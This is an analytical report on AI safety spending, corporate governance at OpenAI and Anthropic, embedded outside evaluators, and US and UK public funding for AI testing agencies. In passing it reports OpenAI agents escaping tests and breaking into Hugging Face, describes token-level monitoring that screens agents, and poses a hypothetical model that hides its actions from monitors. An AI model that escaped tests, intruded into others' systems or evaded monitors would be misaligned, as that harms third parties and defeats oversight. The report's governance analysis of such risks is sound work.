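Monitoring is a different kind of expense because the company pays for it every time it runs a model. OpenAI says its 20% overhead is an average, and that the overhead varies widely between kinds of work. It would be higher if the automated investigators had to examine everything, but cheaper detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass on only the suspicious cases.

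A company with a fixed number of chips that monitored all its research this way would have about 83% of them left for the research. Under Gan's square-root rule, the pace would fall to 91% and the 18 months would become 19. OpenAI's slowdown should be smaller, because it requires monitoring only for reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for any other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), so the cost reduces either its profits or its research.

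Anthropic also oversees its agents, but it has not published what this costs. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened every action before an agent could take it. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that the company blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions, and any false alarms among them presumably delayed someone's work.

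These running costs look large compared with the direct cost of investigating an accident. Forlini reported that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic was spending about $60 million a day on compute that spring, so the same amount would pay for between two and six hours of its compute. An executive who compared the cost of monitoring only with the cost of the investigation would conclude that monitoring wasted money.

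The repairs cost OpenAI much more. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many training and testing jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Capability researchers therefore bore most of the delay, which was unusual for a company whose safety researchers had once complained of getting the worst chips.

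### Delay, staff and insurance

Revenue figures give a very rough idea of what a delay costs. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. If this growth depended entirely on new models and every model had arrived six weeks later, third-quarter revenue would have been about 16%, or $2.6 billion, lower.

The actual cost of a six-week delay must be far below $2.6 billion, because customers also find new uses for models they already have. But even a tenth of that, $260 million, would exceed the roughly $180 million that Anthropic seems to spend on safety compute in a quarter. For a fast-growing company, waiting for a safety test probably costs more than running it.

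A pause doesn't reduce the bill for chips either. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. A leader who stops a training run has to find other work for the chips or pay for them to sit idle. The freed chips can help safety teams, but only if the teams have experiments ready to run.

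Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. But it also presented using AI to improve AI as essential to keeping up with rivals. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down how much it would give up for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A costly delay after the share sale could therefore surprise shareholders who took the company's wording at face value.

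Staff are harder to price than chips. When Anthropic transferred staff in November, it gave up whatever they would have built in their old teams. Experienced people also take a long time to replace, and a company can't double its safety staff as quickly as it can reassign a cluster of chips.

In many industries, better safety lowers insurance premiums. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. An executive therefore can't use a lower premium as evidence that a safety team has reduced the chance of disaster.

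### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Refusing a customer can be costly too, especially when the customer is the government. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

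The department had made two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

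Anthropic has not published an estimate of what the dispute has cost. Nolan reports that the company warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the company's revenue reached $11.6 billion in April to June, more than twice its revenue for all of 2025, and it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion.

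Those results show that Anthropic could afford to refuse, though it might have earned even more if it had agreed. Its shortage of chips helped, because other customers were already waiting and could use the compute that federal agencies gave up. A company with idle chips, or one that depended on government contracts, would have lost more money by refusing.

The appeals ruling could make such refusals more expensive for other companies. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Developers use the same ability to enforce limits on what customers do with a model. If governments treat that ability as a reason to exclude a supplier, companies that want their business have less reason to build safeguards that the buyer can't remove.

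The dispute is good evidence that leaders' convictions matter, because Anthropic held its position against the president and took the government to court. Yet that same February it gave up its promise to pause, citing competition. The size of the potential loss may explain the difference. Anthropic lost one important customer and some goodwill by refusing the Pentagon, while a long pause could have left it behind the leading companies. Its leaders may believe equally strongly in both principles and still be able to keep only the one that puts less at risk.

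### How much the work is worth to society

Whether a company should bear these costs depends on what the work is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones approached the question as a US safety regulator would. Government agencies value an American life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's annual output per person of $85,000. Jones adds that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

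A high value on avoiding a risk doesn't justify spending if the money achieves nothing, so Jones includes its effectiveness. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

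Jones's fuller model gives a much higher baseline of 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It assumes that the risk of extinction is 1%, that money could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The decade of spending lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, but it is worth the money in the model because the remaining lives of people alive today are valued so highly, even without counting future generations.

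The result depends heavily on how well the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, for example, the best amount would be zero. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk of extinction, so the model is a stronger reason to measure that effect than to choose any particular budget.

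*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly large figure, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the risks are as low as the most optimistic AI experts believe. But that figure is the value of removing the risk completely, which no company or government can offer, so it shouldn't be read as a sensible budget.

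One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, about 400 times the roughly $700 million that Anthropic seems to spend annually on safety compute. Jones calculated what a whole country should spend, and a company's owners receive only a tiny part of the benefit, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic should spend 400 times as much. Jones says the AI companies' choices have huge effects on other people, and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. At Anthropic's spending rate in the spring of 2026, a 5% tax on its compute bill alone would raise about $1.1 billion a year, more than the company appears to spend on safety compute.

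## Whether boards and trusts can hold leaders to their commitments

Owners receive only a small part of the benefit of safety work, so a board that answers only to them has little reason to insist on it. To address this, OpenAI gave power over its board to a nonprofit and Anthropic gave it to a trust, neither of which exists to make money. In 2023 OpenAI's board used its greatest power, firing the chief executive, and had to reverse the decision within five days. Anthropic's arrangement has not yet faced a public conflict of that kind.

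### What a board needs besides its powers

A board can influence safety work by hiring or dismissing the chief executive, approving the budget, demanding reports and setting executives' pay. Dismissal is the most drastic and riskiest of these powers. Demanding reports takes almost no money or effort and may be underrated. If OpenAI's directors had asked in 2023 for a quarterly list of the safety team's rejected chip requests, they would have learned within months whether the company was keeping its 20% pledge.

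Directors need information to use any of these powers, and most of it comes from the executives they supervise. Boards usually meet a few times a year. A worrying test result may pass through a research lead, a head of safety and the chief executive before it reaches the board, and each of them has some reason to soften it. Directors also need enough independence to act on bad news, and they have less of it if their wealth depends on the share price or they owe their seats to the chief executive. And they need their own advisers, because a director who can't interpret a safety test has to trust whoever presents it.

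### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on its members. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. In its statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with directors but gave no examples.

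The directors had struggled to find out what was happening at OpenAI. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors and that Murati had supplied much of the evidence. The board's case therefore relied heavily on two executives who both soon joined the campaign to bring Altman back.

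Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They also had money at stake, because the company had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board that kept only one of the existing directors, D'Angelo.

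The employees' threat to leave was enough to defeat the board without a challenge to its legal authority. The threat was credible because Microsoft could give them chips, salaries and access to much of the same technology. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to build or check its models.

A better-prepared board might have won. The directors explained very little, even to senior staff, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. They might have kept more support if they had shown employees a documented breach of a safety rule and had a respected successor ready. They did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation, though he rejoined the board in March 2024.

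The investigation's findings also make the episode a poor test of how a board would fare in a dispute about safety. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

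### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after the company dissolved the Superalignment team. Altman was one of the first members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when the board made the committee independent and named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair.

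The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, because they supervise charitable assets, and they set conditions for not doing so. Under Delaware's:

- the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
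- on safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests;
- the safety committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- the committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

This is formally a stronger safety mandate than almost any other corporate board has, but the two boards consisted largely of the same people when OpenAI restructured. Delaware required only that two foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. A foundation director who thinks the company's board has been careless may therefore be judging his own work. The explicit power to halt also applies to releases, but OpenAI never meant to release the models that broke into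 Hugging Face. The committee can review how OpenAI develops models and demand other safeguards, but it would have to know what was happening inside a test.

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who negotiated his state's conditions, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state official can go to court even if every director, employee and investor supports the chief executive, and that independence would have helped OpenAI's old board in 2023.

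### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some control of the company to people who don't profit from it. The trust has five seats for trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's terms insulate them from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three later, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of some important board decisions.

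Critics doubted that this gave the trust any real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The October 2026 prospectus answered many of these questions.

Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use that share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, therefore need the support of two of the other five founders.

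| Who | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No vote on general shareholder matters |
| The seven founders | Elect the other directors and control general shareholder votes | Cannot choose the trust's directors |
| Employees | Vote on a few matters through Class E shares | No vote on general shareholder matters |
| Public shareholders | Up to 49.9% of general votes | Cannot outvote the founders |
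| The board | Supervises the company and its chief executive | The trust can replace its majority |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and can only change the directors who might. The trust's power may not be final either, since Mowshowitz's reading is that founders and employees together can overrule it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the employees' vote only as covering "certain limited matters".

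The founders' 50.1% share of the votes will last until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, the Los Angeles Times reported. Two people or even one might therefore direct that share for a time. After that, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly.

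The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organizations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on others to interpret technical evidence. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. The Standard notes that stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

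### A dispute over one model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that sometimes hides its actions from the company's monitors. The head of safety wants three months to find out why. The chief executive wants to launch in two weeks, because a rival has just released something better and he thinks the existing safeguards will catch any serious trouble. Suppose also that the board has seven directors, four of them elected by the trust.

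The dispute has to reach the board first. The head of safety could tell the safety and risk committee, but she reports to the chief executive and may fear losing her job. If she says nothing and the summary for directors describes the problem as "under investigation", the model goes on sale and nobody uses any of the powers in the prospectus.

If she does speak up and the trust's four directors agree with her, they can order the delay by four votes to three and dismiss the chief executive if he refuses. The founders' Class F share would be little help to him, because they could use it to replace only the three directors who already agree with him. Shareholders would also find the delay hard to challenge in court, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

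The founders could still try to overrule the trust with the employees' help. If Mowshowitz is right about that power, the employees would decide the dispute, much as OpenAI's did in 2023. They could vote instead of threatening to resign, but they would still own shares, admire some of the founders and know only what managers had told them. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its safety mission might well side with the directors. The founders could also threaten to leave, and the directors would have to consider who else could run the company.

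The trust is better suited to replacing a careless board over a year than to stopping one launch. Suppose two of the trust's four directors side with the chief executive, and the board votes five to two to launch. The trustees could remove those two and elect people who favor a delay, but they would have to learn of the dispute, agree among themselves, find replacements and call another board meeting, all within two weeks. The 2023 plan for advance notice covered decisions that might materially affect the business, and an ordinary model release might not qualify.

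The trust could also turn out to be less cautious than the founders. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If the founders wanted the three months and the trust's directors thought the danger exaggerated, the directors could use the same four votes to press for a launch. That seems unlikely while the founders run the company, but how well the trust's power protects safety will depend on who holds it.

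### When directors break the law by not looking

Directors of Delaware companies also have a legal duty of oversight, which lawyers trace to a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. A shareholder who sues for breach of this duty has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board or by knowingly ignoring the warnings of a system they had. Poor judgment and even gross carelessness aren't enough, so most of these lawsuits fail early.

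*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how a shareholder lawsuit over a board's failure to monitor risk could succeed. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, and in 2015 some of it infected people with listeria, killing three. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's lawsuit because Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it because these were the work of managers and regulators, not the board. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems, even though the company had been finding listeria in its plants for years. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks "mission critical" to the business.

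A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. They also alleged that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem and left the plane flying. The judge let the central claims proceed. Both cases settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

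Safety is clearly central to a frontier AI company's business, but a shareholder suing its directors over safety would still face obstacles. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed safety law, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for missing an ordinary business risk. In 2022 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, although its full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The shareholders had not shown that the company broke a law, and a board committee had received a briefing. California's SB 53 makes a similar claim against an AI company easier, because a developer that ignores its own published safety framework is now breaking the law.

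OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so a shareholder could hardly claim that their boards had no system for overseeing safety. The shareholder would have to prove that directors knew about a specific danger and chose to do nothing. The warning at OpenAI in late May 2026 probably wouldn't be enough, because even the leaders who handled the server failure in July had not grasped it. But OpenAI's directors now know that its agents can escape from tests. If they received reports of another escape route and did nothing before a second break-in, the case against them would be much stronger.

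The duty also protects shareholders, not the public. Any damages go to the company, and someone whose hospital was hacked by an AI agent can't use this law to sue the developer's board. Directors of public benefit corporations have a separate duty to balance interests, but only fairly large shareholders can enforce it. Once the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, which a group of worried investors could easily hold between them. The law gives directors a good reason to create a committee, put safety on the agenda and keep minutes, but much less reason to overrule a confident chief executive, since a board that considers a warning in good faith and makes the wrong decision is usually safe from liability.

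### Boards of companies that buy AI

Surveys suggest that many boards elsewhere still pay little attention to AI or know little about it. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), 28% of respondents whose organizations used AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and only 17% said the board was. Respondents, surveyed in mid-2024, could name more than one person or body. In Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025), a survey of nearly 700 directors and executives, about a third said AI was not on their board's agenda, and two-thirds said their board had little or no knowledge or experience of it.

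Companies have been adding policies and staff since then. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, while the number of AI governance jobs grew by 17%. These figures don't show whether directors read the policies or meet the new staff. It would help if they did, because developers would have a commercial reason to produce safety evidence if customers' boards asked for it before signing large contracts, and boards that have never discussed AI won't ask.

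### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator could supply information that executives have not filtered. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's break-in. They received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

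METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but don't need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine how good the company's alignment tests are, and Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has the best-documented terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

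| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models undermine safeguards |
| Talking to staff | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague in the same field | Staff approved by OpenAI; others only after OpenAI is told |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
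| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Right of reply | May say whether a redaction was justified | May explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

The rule on conversations with employees may be the most restrictive of Apollo's terms. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but an engineer's account may be the only evidence that a manager ignored a warning.

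OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also ask evaluators to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay can be reasonable if a report describes a security hole that engineers haven't yet closed, but it can also hold back an awkward finding until after a launch.

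Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and critics don't think these terms provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4 Nightingale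 was warning the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

Whether evaluators can help hold leaders to their promises depends more on which subjects they assess than on their access to messages. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could assess very well whether a model hides its reasoning and never learn that executives had refused a safety team's request for chips. METR's remit at Anthropic does include company practices, so METR could in principle report such a refusal.

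Anthropic's redactions could still leave readers with little to check. In November METR published a separate study of how fast the company was developing AI, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted, "We redacted a lot." He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a plausible safety reason, but a company could say the same to protect its lead. METR has the right to dispute redactions in public, so readers can at least learn whether someone who saw the hidden material thought it needed hiding.

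Evaluators also have to be willing to criticize the companies that give them access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists financial and operational independence among its conditions for a good evaluator. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back.

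Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't replace them with someone friendlier. METR can only publish what it finds, but a company's directors can order a change. An evaluator would therefore be most useful to directors if it could brief the safety committee privately before a launch, without the chief executive's approval.

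## Whether public funding outlasts the officials who back it: the United States and Britain

CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British agencies that test frontier AI models, can't order companies to change anything, as bank regulators can. Both agencies date from November 2023, and both countries have since replaced the leaders who founded the agencies. If public support for safety work depends on who is in office, the agencies' budgets may have fallen when those leaders left.

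### Two institutes from one summit

Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, acted first. In April 2023 his government promised £100 million for a task force on the most capable AI models, and in June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Sunak then hosted a safety summit for governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, where he turned the task force into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

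President Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week. It placed the institute in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had worked on measurement for more than a century. Congress did not give the institute its own funding until March 2024.

Both founders soon left office. Labour's Keir Starmer defeated Sunak in July 2024. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and on his first day he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI.

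In August 2024 Starmer's government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it later revived. But it kept the safety institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks and not work on bias or free speech.

The institute did not lose funding when it was renamed. It got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, which Mint calls the largest of any agency that tests cutting-edge AI. The £240 million probably covers about three and a half years of that budget, since British departments usually get their budgets for several years at once.

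Another increase came in the October 2026 budget. Labour was still in power, but John Healey had replaced Rachel Reeves as chancellor. The government promised the institute an additional £120 million, and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reported that AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised £200 million of credits for using their models. The credits will save the taxpayer money, but officials who rely on them may find it awkward to criticize the companies that supplied them.

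The British institute has therefore kept its funding through a change of party and a change of chancellor. That was not a very hard test, because both governments were friendly to it, and Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The institute has yet to face a minister who thinks its work is pointless, while the American center has faced something much closer to that.

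### Three years at $10 million

Congress gave the American center $10 million in each of three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so the first of these fell entirely under Biden and the last entirely under Trump.

| Fiscal year | Money for the center | President | Name of the center | What changed |
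|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Biden | AI Safety Institute | It started work |
| 2025 | $10 million | Biden, then Trump | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | It lost "safety" from its name |
| 2026 | $10 million | Trump | CAISI | Two directors left and published assessments stopped |
| 2027 | $28 million requested | Trump | CAISSI | Staff began reporting informally to the White House |

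Congress did little to protect the center's money from the administration. For 2026, it instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million on the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. Because the $10 million was a maximum, the administration could apparently have given the center less and spent the difference on NIST's other AI work.

At first the Trump administration changed little besides the name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials said the change reflected a shift toward innovation and standards. The center kept testing models, and later that year it published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American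 ones. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the center permanent, said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents.

The center's position worsened in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website describing the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

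Transformer is likely to sympathize with the center because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a philanthropy that also supports AI safety work. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) confirms both the quick dismissal and the end of publication.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the center's acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The center still had no permanent director in November.

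The center's purpose is to tell the government what AI models can do, but it apparently also had little influence on one of the year's biggest government decisions about AI. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

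In October the White House planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to two of its own, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By then the center had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

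Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The second group has a point, since a test result that reaches the president's advisers may do more good than a published report they never read. Secrecy can also be justified when a report would show hackers what a model can do. But an informal arrangement leaves it unclear who may change a finding, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has changed one while the center publishes nothing.

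### A budget can survive while the work loses influence

The flat US budget is in one way better evidence than Britain's rising one that public funding can last, because the US center kept its appropriation under a Trump administration that disliked the word "safety" and distrusted people connected with Anthropic. One reason may be that $10 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every four hours in spring 2026, is too small to attract budget cutters.

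Yet officials weakened the center in 2026 by replacing its director, stopping its reports and making an important decision largely without it. None of these changes required a vote in Congress or saved a noticeable amount of money, and none would have been visible in the center's appropriation. An administration that doubts the value of safety testing can sideline the testers more easily than it can defund them, and with less of a fight.

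Although the center has less influence now, two people familiar with it told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research. It has also kept respected specialists such as Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. Because its funding has continued, a later administration that wants its advice will find an agency with staff and experience instead of having to build one.

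A flat budget also covers a smaller share of the work each year when the work is growing. Kratsios told Congress in July that the center struggles to recruit experts who could easily earn more in private companies. There are also more models to test, and they are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made earlier. Testers have to examine every step, which takes more time than checking only the final answer.

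The British institute shows what a testing body can do with more support. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American center found. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Because it has no direct regulatory powers, much of its influence depends on ministers and companies continuing to listen. A less interested prime minister could ignore it without cutting its budget, as the White House has done with the American center.

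### Why the published ratios differ

Published comparisons of the two agencies' budgets disagree, mostly because they count the American funds differently. The Associated Press puts the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money as the American center.

The British institute's budget of £66 million a year is about $88 million, at roughly $1.33 to the pound. That is 8.8 times the American appropriation of about $10 million. Transformer also counts a loan of $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology. Adding half of the loan brings the American total for the year to about $15 million, and the British budget is 5.9 times that.

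The ratio of eight could have come from either of two small adjustments. One is to use the $11 million that NIST's budget office gives for the center's 2026 funding, since $88 million is eight times that. The other is to spread £240 million evenly over four years, which gives £60 million a year, or about $80 million, eight times $10 million.

The table compares the same $88 million with the amounts that the center has and the amounts that officials have proposed for it.

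| American figure | Amount per year | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million | 8.8 |
| NIST's figure for 2026 | $11 million | 8.0 |
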